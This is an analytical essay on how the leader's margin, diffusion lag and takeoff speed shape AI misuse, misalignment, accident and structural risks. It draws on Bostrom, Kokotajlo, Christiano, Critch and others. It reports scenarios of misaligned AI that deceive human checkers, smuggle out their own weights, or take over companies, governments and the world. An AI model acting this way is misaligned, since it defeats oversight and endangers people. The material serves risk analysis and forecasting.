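# How the leader's margin and the spread of capabilities shape the balance of AI risks

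## The claim and the variables it uses

Artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe in several ways. A system might pursue goals its makers never intended, a terrorist might use one to build a weapon, or a system running a power grid might make a mistake. Competition might also push companies and governments into risks that none of them wanted. One view is that the distribution of very powerful AI is a better guide to which of these dangers to fear than takeoff speed is. Distribution means how far ahead the leading developer is and how soon everyone else gets what it has. Takeoff speed means how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. People who study these dangers have argued about takeoff speed for years, partly because they expect the answer to settle which danger deserves the most attention.

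### Four sources of risk

In the late 2010s most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division leaves out harms that nobody intends and no malfunction causes, and they added a structural perspective. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind later made misalignment a separate, fourth category in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

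They define misuse as a user deliberately instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent, with "knowingly" meant very broadly. Their example is a model that gives confident answers that pass human checking, even though it has the information to recognise that they are wrong. In an accident, which they call a "mistake", the system lacks that knowledge. For example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.

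Structural risk covers harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system would not have helped. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example, AI might let a state track its rival's submarines and missiles so well that the rival fears losing its ability to retaliate. The rival then escalates early in a crisis, even though every machine has worked as designed.

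These categories overlap. Shah and colleagues say that theirs do, and that they leave things out. They imagine a misaligned system recruiting a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018 is a real example. It looked at first like a failure of machine vision, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

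If a rushed developer releases a misaligned system, one analyst will classify the disaster as an accident caused by misalignment, and another as a structural failure caused by racing. This choice affects any claim about which source of risk dominates. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the first approach and lists racing and proliferation as factors that worsen other risks. Either convention works if used consistently throughout an argument.

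The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it counts loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability. That grouping would hide much of what matters here, since misalignment and ordinary error may respond quite differently to competition.

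### Shares and absolute risks

"Which danger to fear" can mean either the probability of a catastrophe from one source or that source's share of the total probability. The two can move in opposite directions. In the example below, researchers find a much better alignment method while companies get slightly better at screening users. The figures are invented, and the sources are treated as mutually exclusive so that their probabilities add up.

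| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 12% | 3% |
| Misuse | 4% | 3% |
| Accident | 1% | 1% |
| Structural pressure | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 20% | 10% |

The probability of a misuse catastrophe has fallen by a quarter, but its share has risen from 20% to 30%. The structural share has doubled, although nothing structural has changed. Someone who saw only the shares might think misuse was getting worse, even though no source of risk has become more dangerous.

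In some cases, the absolute risk of misuse would also rise. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though alignment need not do so in principle. A system that reliably does what people want may also do it for people who want to cause harm. If misuse in the example rose to 6% instead of falling to 3%, its share would be 46% of a 13% total. The share rises in both versions, so a government could use a theory that predicts shares to decide how to divide its attention, but not to judge whether the world has become safer.

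### Speed, polarity, margin and lag

Takeoff speed is different from timelines, which concern when powerful AI arrives. A late arrival could still bring a fast takeoff. People also use the term "takeoff" loosely. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects definitions because people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often turned out, when pressed, to mean something unexpected. Even a slow takeoff, as the French AI safety centre CeSIA describes it, might show up as economic growth of 10% to 30% a year before accelerating further.

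Continuity is also distinct from takeoff speed, which is measured in calendar time. Shah and colleagues assume that AI will not make large jumps relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, but they assume no limit on progress per calendar year. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort grows rapidly, and progress that is smooth relative to inputs can look abrupt in calendar time.

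An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds the most powerful AI and multipolar if several do. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligent systems, while others count companies or states. The totals can differ because one company could run many systems. Bostrom cautions in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a singleton, his word for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could express the wills of many people or of a handful.

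The leader's margin is how many months the most advanced developer is ahead of the next one. Diffusion lag is the time between one developer first having a capability and some stated wider group having it. The group has to be stated because the lag to ten rich laboratories and the lag to anyone with a good computer may differ by years. It also matters whether "having" a capability means using a model through the developer's service or holding its weights, because the developer can refuse dangerous requests, monitor use and cut customers off from its service, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without those controls.

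The margin can be small while the lag is long, or the reverse. Two laboratories might be a month apart and both keep their models closed, while the public waits two years for an equivalent. Or a spy might steal the weights of a developer a year ahead of everyone else. The thief would have the capability within days but would still lack the staff and chips to build the next model, so the leader would keep much of its research advantage.

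### Three different gaps

"The gap" in AI can mean the leading developer's lead over the second, the leading country's lead over a rival, or the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Suppose Company A leads, Company B in the same country is two months behind, the best company in a rival country is eight months behind, and the best open-weight model is fourteen months behind. The gap is then two, eight or fourteen months, depending on the meaning used. The two-month gap describes the pressure on A's managers, generals will ask about the eight-month gap, and the fourteen-month gap bears most directly on terrorists.

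Safety plans depend on which of these gaps is meant. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) includes one plan that uses one to three years of lead time secured by the US government, and another that uses a leading company's own lead of two to nine months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes the leader has one to twelve months before a trailing company, American or foreign, overtakes it, so its single estimate covers both the developer gap and the country gap.

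A government can also change which gap counts as the leader's margin. If the leading country merged A and B into a single national project, the margin would grow from two months to eight without any improvement in research, while the open-weight gap would stay at fourteen months.

### The old pairing of speed with winners

For a long time people discussed speed and distribution together, pairing fast takeoff with one winner and slow takeoff with many. Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrases the usual argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. In the early picture, associated with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one project's AI improved itself explosively and left everyone behind. Critics thought this unrealistic and expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth spread among many factions by trade and theft. A wiki table, *Comparison of AI takeoff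 scenarios*, shows the same pairing. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff gets a "yes" for both a discontinuity and a unipolar outcome, and Paul Christiano's slow takeoff gets a "no" for both.

The pairing has some merit because each month of lead is worth more when progress is fast. Alexander (2025), in *My takeaways from AI 2027*, describes a transition to superintelligence that might take a single year. In that scenario, the first nation to get there gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all rivals), and open models fall too far behind to act as a check.

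Inferring a single winner from a fast takeoff requires an assumption about the size of the lead, which people tend to leave out. If two developers follow the same path, the difference in capability between them depends on how fast capability grows along it and how many months separate them. A very fast takeoff may not produce a single winner if the leader is only a few days ahead, and a slower one might if the lead is years long. Kokotajlo argued for the second possibility in a 2019 post, and Kokotajlo's row in the wiki table is the exception to the pattern because it combines no discontinuity with a unipolar outcome. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later called one of the post's key arguments importantly flawed, so the post is better evidence that this combination is coherent than that it is likely. According to a reader's summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom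 had also thought the leading project might gain a decisive advantage even if the takeoff is not fast.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein separate the variables with a little algebra. Let T be the time a system needs for takeoff, A the time it then needs to mount an attack that permanently disables a rival, D the time a rival needs to prepare a defence, and L the rival's lag. Counting from the start of the first system's takeoff, the earliest attack comes at T + A and the earliest defence at L + T + D. The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes first:

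T + A < L + T + D, which simplifies to A < L + D.

Takeoff time cancels out of the calculation. In one worked case, the average lag is 60, the attack time is 6 and the defence time is 3, and a unipolar outcome is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the probability of a unipolar outcome is about 0.3%.

The cancellation holds only if both systems take equally long over takeoff, and speed can still affect the result through the other terms. According to the paper, more advanced systems would have shorter attack and defence times, and unpredictable jumps in capability could lengthen the lag. Speed and margin may well be correlated, then, even though they are separate variables.

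Earlier work also played down speed. Hubinger, in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, considered speed and continuity less important than many other axes, and focused instead on how similar the AI systems would be to one another. The model in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* has separate outputs for takeoff speed and the distribution of advanced AI.

### The claim in three parts

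The proposal is that a large leader's margin makes concentrated power and a single point of failure more likely, a small margin makes racing more likely, and a short diffusion lag makes misuse more likely. Different people argue for each part.

Bostrom reasons that closer competition makes it less likely that one developer becomes strong enough to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, so a wide margin makes it more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the *The Free World Must Prevail* chapter of Situational Awareness, expects militaries without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed within years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a lone superintelligence would be a single point of failure. If each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single one would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population would. They think the large population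 is the better bet, though they concede that prolonged conflict among the systems could kill or injure humans.

The arithmetic assumes that the throws are independent, but Bostrom notes that systems built from the same template might all contain the same flaw. A hundred near-copies would then amount to one throw. A small margin therefore removes the single point of failure only if the rivals' systems don't share a serious flaw.

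Bostrom also gives a clear account of racing. Suppose a finished system needs six more months of work to make it controllable. A developer with a longer lead can stop and do that work, but one with a shorter lead who stops to do it would lose first place to a less careful competitor. The more close competitors there are, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. The same holds if safety reduces performance, for instance if the safe version runs a hundred times slower. This shows that a margin permits caution, but not that a leader would use it that way.

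For misuse, Bostrom imagines biotechnology maturing until it is cheap to engineer a devastating microorganism but not to protect against one. The chance of avoiding a release then falls as more independent actors get the technology. If, for illustration, each actor independently had a 1% chance of releasing the microorganism, there would be a 95% chance that none of five actors would release it, but only a 13% chance with two hundred. A shorter lag between the leader and its followers means that two hundred actors have the technology sooner and defenders have less time to prepare. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to increase such risks drastically, and they doubt that defence can keep up. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according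 to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The lag already matters because these safeguards protect people only until a model without them can give the same help.

None of these authors combines the three parts into an alternative to takeoff speed. Bostrom comes closest. He judges that openness matters strategically more because it tends to tighten the race than because it tends to accelerate AI development. But that comparison concerns how soon advanced AI arrives, rather than takeoff speed. Openness also shrinks both the margin and the lag, so his analysis cannot show which of the two causes the harm.

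Barnett and Scher offer a partial check on the claim, because they rate the same dangers under different arrangements. In their ratings, replacing today's lightly regulated competition with a centralised US national project lowers misuse from high to low and raises authoritarian lock-in from medium to high, which is broadly consistent with the claim. War also rises from medium to high, which makes sense if the domestic and foreign gaps are considered separately, since the project removes domestic rivals but leaves foreign ones racing. If they are right, distribution changes the mix of dangers a good deal but has rather little effect on the one that worries them most, loss of control, which they rate high under both arrangements.

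## How the size of a lead compares with the length of takeoff

A six-month lead in AI could be worth very little or be enough to take over the world, depending on how much progress happens in that time. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that takeoff will probably be explosive, but he treats the number of winners as a separate question. He answers it in the fifth chapter by comparing the gap between rivals with the length of takeoff.

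He measures takeoff from when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult to when it reaches strong superintelligence, far beyond the combined abilities of humanity. On the way the system may pass a "crossover", after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to weeks, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

A project could have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world, without using it. Kokotajlo imagines a project with a well-aligned AI that declines to take over and instead helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. The advantage also has to belong to somebody. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, points out that copies of one AI could outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone control of the world, if many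 customers with different aims were running them.

### Lags in earlier technology races

If takeoff lasts days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects could go through it at the same time without any getting far ahead. Bostrom estimated how long the slower superpower took to catch up in six Cold War technologies to gauge how long a typical lead lasts.

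| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 |

All six lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom concludes that two projects are highly unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but that several would very probably go through a slow one concurrently. With a moderate takeoff, either outcome is possible.

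These numbers are rough, and Bostrom warns that they depend on what counts as an equivalent capability. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953, and using that date would cut the second lag from three years to less than one. All six races also involved heavy hardware and two very determined governments. Bostrom suggests that mathematical discoveries might be a closer parallel to AI. His example is public-key encryption, whose main ideas British government cryptographers had several years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. He found it harder to give typical lags for large software projects, because companies release software in instalments and rival products rarely do quite the same things.

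Bostrom expects some minimum gap to remain even if spying and globalisation shorten the lags. One project will have better staff or a better idea, and a rival that notices may still need months to change its approach. Adding competitors would narrow the gap between first and second place only slowly, and there are rarely more than a handful of serious ones.

### Writing the comparison as a ratio

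Bostrom's comparison can be written as L/T, where L is the leader's margin at the start of its takeoff and T is the length of the takeoff. If L/T is 1 or more, the leader finishes by the time the follower starts; otherwise, their takeoffs overlap. The table below compares some of the Cold War lags with takeoffs of three lengths.

| Length of takeoff | Lag of 1 month | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 36 months | Lag of 60 months |
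|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4.3 | 17 | 157 | 261 |
| 1 year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 years | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

The ratios are all above 1 in the top row and all well below 1 in the bottom row, so the exact lag hardly matters if takeoff is very fast or very slow. It matters a great deal in the middle row, so anyone who expects takeoff to last months or a few years can't say much about the number of winners without knowing the lag.

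A leader that is 2 months ahead in a 6-month takeoff has the same L/T, one third, as a leader that is 12 months ahead in a 36-month takeoff. The first takeoff is six times as fast, but each leader is a third of the way through when its follower begins.

The leader is also ahead by the same factor if both takeoffs follow the same curve, with one stretched over a longer period. Suppose takeoff lasts T months and multiplies some measure of capability by 1,000 at a steady exponential rate, and the follower is L months behind. After t months the leader has reached 1,000^(t/T) times the starting level and the follower 1,000^((t − L)/T), so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1,000^(L/T). With L/T at one third, the leader is ten times as capable as the follower in both cases. If the leader in the 6-month takeoff were 4 months ahead instead of 2, it would be a hundred times as capable, although takeoff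 would be no faster.

Real takeoffs may not be so steady, which is why Bostrom thinks the overlap between projects can be misleading. The important gap is the one between them at the end of takeoff. He compares them to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens once the first gets over the top and speeds downhill.

In Bostrom's worked example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead, so L/T is one half. The leader takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, finishing in month 12. The follower starts in month 6 and doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom thinks the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, even though the two takeoffs overlap for six months. If T covers only the steep last three months, L/T is 2, which better reflects the leader's position. The ratio for the whole takeoff understates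 the lead when most of the progress comes at the end.

The ratio may seem to conflict with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, A < L + D, in which takeoff time cancelled out. Their attack time A and defence time D are in months, though, and a faster takeoff might shorten both. If they shrink in proportion to T, so that A = aT and D = dT, the condition for a single winner becomes:

aT < L + dT, which simplifies to L/T > a − d.

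If attack and defence depend instead on building factories or moving ships, A and D may hardly change, and the lead in months is what counts. How useful the ratio is therefore depends on how much of a conflict would speed up along with research.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a short but decisive lead

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a soft takeoff could still have a single winner. He used a forecast from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. On that assumption, Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would be able to take over.

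Kokotajlo starts from military history, claiming that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, for instance, and he thinks Germany in 1939 would have overwhelmed the world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough at the old pace, a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and 0.3 years, or about four months, when it is 100 times faster. The lead needed shrinks in proportion to the time progress takes, so this is the L/T comparison again.

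The 30-year figure is open to doubt. A German army sent back to 1910 would have needed more fuel and spare parts than the industry of the time could supply. The figure also comes from great powers, which already had a sizeable share of the world's resources, and a company would have much further to grow.

Kokotajlo also gave two reasons why a project could stay that far ahead. He expected leaks and successful spying to increase only a little, because projects would still consist of people in ordinary institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. He also didn't think the leader would have to sell its discoveries to survive, since DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept covering the losses.

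In his main scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales reduce its lead to six months. He says this would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at his range of 10 to 100 times the old speed, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years. Six months would match the 30-year lead he considers sufficient only if progress were 60 times faster, which is in the upper half of his range.

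### The mistake about clock time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem, which he says none of the post's critics had noticed. As *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains, he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead in clock time.

In his model, several projects discover ideas, and each can hoard an idea or share it with everyone. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. If every project hoards everything, the leader's stock of extra ideas keeps growing, but its lead in years stays the same. Kokotajlo had inferred from the growing stock that the lead in years would grow too.

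He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway on-ramp, one three seconds behind the other. If each gains 2 metres per second every second, the first is 9 metres ahead when the second sets off. Twelve seconds later, the first car is doing 108 km/h and is 81 metres ahead. The distance has grown ninefold, but the second car still passes every point on the road three seconds after the first.

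The leader does worse if most ideas are public. Kokotajlo supposes that it discovers only 10% of its ideas itself and gets the other 90% from research that everyone can use. Because the public research advances the leader and its rivals equally, the leader's advantage in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in clock time shrinks dramatically.

Suppose a leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, so it needs three years to reach the leader's present position. Then progress speeds up tenfold. Each year both projects get 90 public ideas, while the leader finds another 10 and the rival another 9. After three years at this pace, the leader's advantage has grown from 30 ideas to 33. But the rival now gains 99 ideas a year, so it is only four months behind.

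| | Before the speed-up | Tenfold speed-up, everyone hoards | Tenfold speed-up, 90% public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's extra ideas | 30 | 300 | 33 |
| Rival's new ideas per year | 10 | 100 | 99 |
| Lead in clock time | 3 years | 3 years | 4 months |

Under Kokotajlo's own rule, a leader needs three years when progress is ten times faster, so four months is far too little. He writes that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be "almost as hard as growing a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead" in the 20th century.

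One reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the number of extra ideas rather than on clock time. Kokotajlo thought it might, and called his model "a bit janky". Even if it does, the leader wouldn't benefit much when 90% of ideas are public, because an advantage of 33 ideas is hardly better than one of 30.

Doing more of the research in-house would help the leader. Kokotajlo thinks a corporation that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. If the leader finds 30 ideas a year, its rival finds 10, and both get 70 public ones, the leader's advantage grows from 30 ideas to 90 over three years. The rival, gaining 80 ideas a year, is then about 13 months behind. That lead is much longer than four months but still well short of three years. For 30% to be enough at this speed, the leader's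 private ideas would also have to make its own research faster, which these figures leave out.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano doubted that a small group could get so far ahead. In a guest section of Grace's 2014 post, he argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime alliance. A small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same estimate, a project spending a hundred billion dollars would have to become only 100 times as productive, so his objection weakens as projects grow.

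A commenter replied that a project could aim to defeat the world's armies instead of outproducing its economy, or could steal what it needed. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm was to get away with large-scale theft. He did allow one way to gain a sudden advantage, which was for AI research to abruptly become the most valuable thing in the world, so that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then have 90% of them. He thought this unlikely unless the change took people by surprise.

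His answer to Kokotajlo's 2019 post was mainly that a project has to buy chips, energy and other companies' technology. In a booming economy, projects that sell their products will earn more and buy more, and a project that hoards everything will fall behind. Kokotajlo replied that investors or a parent company could support a hoarder for several years, and that a government could do the same through taxes. Investors may struggle to keep up if the economy is growing very quickly, but tax revenue would grow with the economy, so Kokotajlo's reply works better for a national project than for a private one.

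According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He and Kokotajlo therefore disagreed mostly about companies. Kokotajlo was thinking of a company that takes over the government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, rather than by going to war with the United States. He thought the company's own AI systems would probably have taken it over first.

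Small groups have sometimes taken over much larger ones. In the discussion under Grace's post, one reader cited the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others objected that disease and many local rebels had helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too. That is a fair answer, but success would then depend at least as much on politics, which neither L nor T measures, as on a technological lead.

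### Whether leaks would keep pace

Some of the original argument might still hold if leaks and spying speed up less than research does, as a reader suggested in a comment on Kokotajlo's correction. Recruiting an informant depends on human relationships, and a spy may need years to reach a useful position. If research speeds up tenfold and thefts don't become more frequent, the leader makes ten times as many discoveries between thefts. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter, but wasn't sure it would be enough to offset the automatic shrinking of the lead. He still thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change.

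The suggestion has two weaknesses. Slower spying protects only what the leader keeps secret, so it does little for a leader that gets 90% of its ideas from public research. And if there is ten times as much to steal and thefts are equally frequent, each theft may be ten times as valuable. Bostrom notes that an AI could be especially easy to steal because it is software, which a thief could send over a network or carry out on a portable drive. By contrast, a spy in the Manhattan Project could pass on designs, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium.

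### What speed still changes

People who disagree about takeoff speed disagree about T, and some expect it to be so short that the size of the margin stops mattering. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a debate transcript, Yudkowsky expects the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. A slightly weaker AI would exist first, but perhaps only a couple of hours earlier, and it might have very little effect on the world. He points out that chimpanzees share most of our brain machinery but have come nowhere near reaching the Moon. If he is right, a lead of one day could be enough. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy first, with world output doubling over a full four years before it doubles in one.

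The leader's margin can matter more under intermediate forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson. He expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. A six-month lead is an eighth of that four-year period but half of the final year, so its relative size depends heavily on when one starts counting.

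A faster takeoff raises L/T only to the extent that the leader keeps its margin. When every project keeps its ideas private, a tenfold speed-up cuts T to a tenth and leaves L at three years, so the ratio rises tenfold. When 90% of ideas are public, L falls almost as much as T, and the ratio rises by only about a tenth. Even a very fast takeoff then does very little to produce a single winner. Forecasts of who wins therefore need estimates of the leader's margin, the speed of takeoff, and how much of the leader's progress is private.

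Besides affecting who wins, the speed of takeoff affects how long governments have to act. A leader with a 2-month lead in a 6-month takeoff is as far ahead in capability as one with a 12-month lead in a 36-month takeoff. But a government that wants to negotiate a treaty or train inspectors before the second project catches up has two months in the first case and a year in the second.

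## Fast takeoff with many developers and slow takeoff with one

Most forecasts pair a fast takeoff with one winner and a slow takeoff with several, so it is hard to tell whether speed or concentration causes the dangers they describe. Considering a fast takeoff with many developers, or a slow one with a single developer, separates the effects of speed from those of concentration.

Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin treated the speed of takeoff and the number of AI systems that take over as separate dimensions in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021). They compared seven stories in which AI systems with goals that people wouldn't want end up making the most important decisions. For each story they asked whether capabilities jump suddenly, whether one AI system or many take over, and what goals the systems have. The first two questions give four combinations.

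| | One system takes over | Several systems take over |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | "Brain in a box": one AI quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | "Flash economy": several AIs become superintelligent within months and divide up the Earth |
| Gradual progress | "Soft takeoff": one AI among many buys more computing power and pulls ahead | Four stories in which people hand more and more of the economy to AI |

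Five of the seven stories have a familiar combination. This count reflects what people have chosen to write about and doesn't show which combinations are likely. "Gradual" also covers a wide range of speeds, since progress in the soft-takeoff story is much faster than today's.

### Several developers within weeks of each other

Suppose three companies each go through a six-month takeoff, and the last starts three weeks after the first. If capability multiplies by 1,000 at a steady rate over those six months, the first company is about twice as capable as the last while both are taking off. How do the dangers differ from those of a six-month takeoff with one company?

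The Astral Codex Ten post *Tales of takeover in CCF world* describes a scenario in which takeoff is fast but continuous and three to ten companies can train the largest models. All copies of one company's model might share the same values and act as a single faction, so adding companies adds factions. If each model has a 10% chance of being aligned, an illustrative figure from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, and the chances are independent, going from one company to three raises the chance of at least one aligned model from 10% to 27% and the chance of at least one misaligned model from 90% to 99.9%. The extra companies help if one aligned model can protect people from the others, and they hurt if one misaligned model is enough to cause a catastrophe.

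Rival factions might also leave humans out of their deals. The post compares humanity to Native Americans caught between European powers, who sometimes wanted them as allies and sometimes didn't. Kokotajlo, who contributed to the post, gives only about a 5% chance that misaligned AIs will happen to keep enough of today's laws and markets for humans to live under them.

Rivalry makes an amnesty for misaligned AIs more promising as a safety measure. A government could offer any AI that admits to being misaligned some of what it wants, such as its own data centre with free electricity. An AI that expects to spend its existence under guard, or bargaining with stronger factions, might accept, whereas one that could take over the world alone would have no reason to. Kokotajlo mainly worries that humans would break the deal.

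Three companies with closed models and good safeguards give a terrorist little more help than one would. The risk of misuse grows if competition for customers weakens the safeguards, or if one of the three releases its weights. The post's example of open access is AutoGPT, a program that let the GPT-4 model plan and carry out tasks. Someone downloaded it and told it to destroy the world. It searched for nuclear weapons, got nowhere, and then tried to gain Twitter followers. In a six-month takeoff, a prank like this might go from harmless to dangerous in only weeks.

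Accidents become more dangerous because the systems can trigger each other. Andrew Critch describes a "flash war" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens annihilation if attacked. One country's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but the system misinforms them and they follow their public orders to retaliate. The war counts as an accident because better detection would make it less likely, but it is also a structural failure because the mutual threats help cause it. If only one power were armed, the same malfunction could happen without starting a war.

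*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) warns that millions or billions of AI agents could cause a cascade by interacting in ways that nobody predicted, even if each agent does exactly what it should. The article compares this to a market "flash crash" that could spread beyond finance.

The structural danger is clearest in Critch's flash economy scenario. A company releases a digital currency and free software for automated bargaining. Within two months, dozens of autonomous organisations use the software to broker deals for profit. By day 90 many of them can predict how human institutions will behave, and by day 150 they have agreements with almost every major company. The organisations give people free houses and cars, so few people object. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and they divide up the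 planet to avoid a war. Eventually the machines use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

Nobody in this story is malicious, and shutting down one organisation would not stop its competitors. Critch thinks such factories may be more likely with several competing owners than with one, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

If the same competitors took several years, people would have more chances to stop a war and could learn from smaller failures, but the pressure to automate would remain. In Critch's slow version, different jobs are automated first and banks respond differently, but companies that keep human managers still fall behind those that don't, and humanity still dies out. Since Critch chose the endings, his stories show how competition could produce this result but not how often it would.

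A slow-takeoff scenario also has to explain why people keep using systems that are visibly going wrong. In a sequel to the 2021 comparison, Martin considers two precedents. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which suggests that people can refrain from using something obviously catastrophic. But carbon emissions kept rising for decades after scientists agreed that they were dangerous. AI could be more like climate change than nuclear weapons if its benefits arrive early and its harms arrive late.

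### A fast transition spread across an economy

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes very fast growth with no single winner. An "em" is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, which its owner can copy and run at different speeds. Ems do almost all the work, most of them think about a thousand times as fast as humans, and the economy doubles roughly every month. This era might last only a year or two by the human calendar.

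Ems have human motives, so this world could avoid the alien goals that people usually fear from misaligned AI. But thieves could copy an em's mind and torture the copy, a severe form of misuse. Accidents could also spread widely because so much of the economy is in a few dense cities. *Variations*, a chapter of the book, suggests that this concentration may make growth more erratic than today.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that because ems live through years in a single day, even a small risk of conflict with humans in each em generation soon adds up. At a thousand times human speed, a 30-year generation takes 11 days. If each generation had a 1% chance of going to war with humans, the chance of war would be about 28% after one year and 49% after two. Caplan expects the risk to grow, since ems would soon have an identity and social life of their own,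 while humans lived off their investments and contributed nothing.

Hanson is less worried about humans losing their wealth. In *Baum on Age of Em*, he points out that retired people keep much of theirs, although they are physically and mentally weaker than the young. He thinks humans should worry more about how soon the em era would end, because nobody knows what would follow. The comparison with retirees is a little too comforting, because workers today expect to retire themselves and often love someone who already has, and ems might have neither reason to protect human property.

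Slower growth would spread Caplan's generations over more human years, giving both sides longer to agree on laws and settle disputes. Hanson thinks there would be time to deal with alignment even if growth were fast, because he estimates that the transition to an AI economy would take about a decade, long enough for ordinary software testing to reveal alignment problems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes this estimate and questions whether the timing of earlier economic transitions is a sound basis for it. If Hanson is right, the slow arrival of his scenario matters more for testing than its fast growth rate.

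### One developer or state in control for years

A slow takeoff could have a single leader if one state controlled the only factories able to make the necessary chips, if the law allowed only one project, or if a project kept its methods secret. The leader would have to keep control for as long as the takeoff lasted, and judging by history, that would be difficult.

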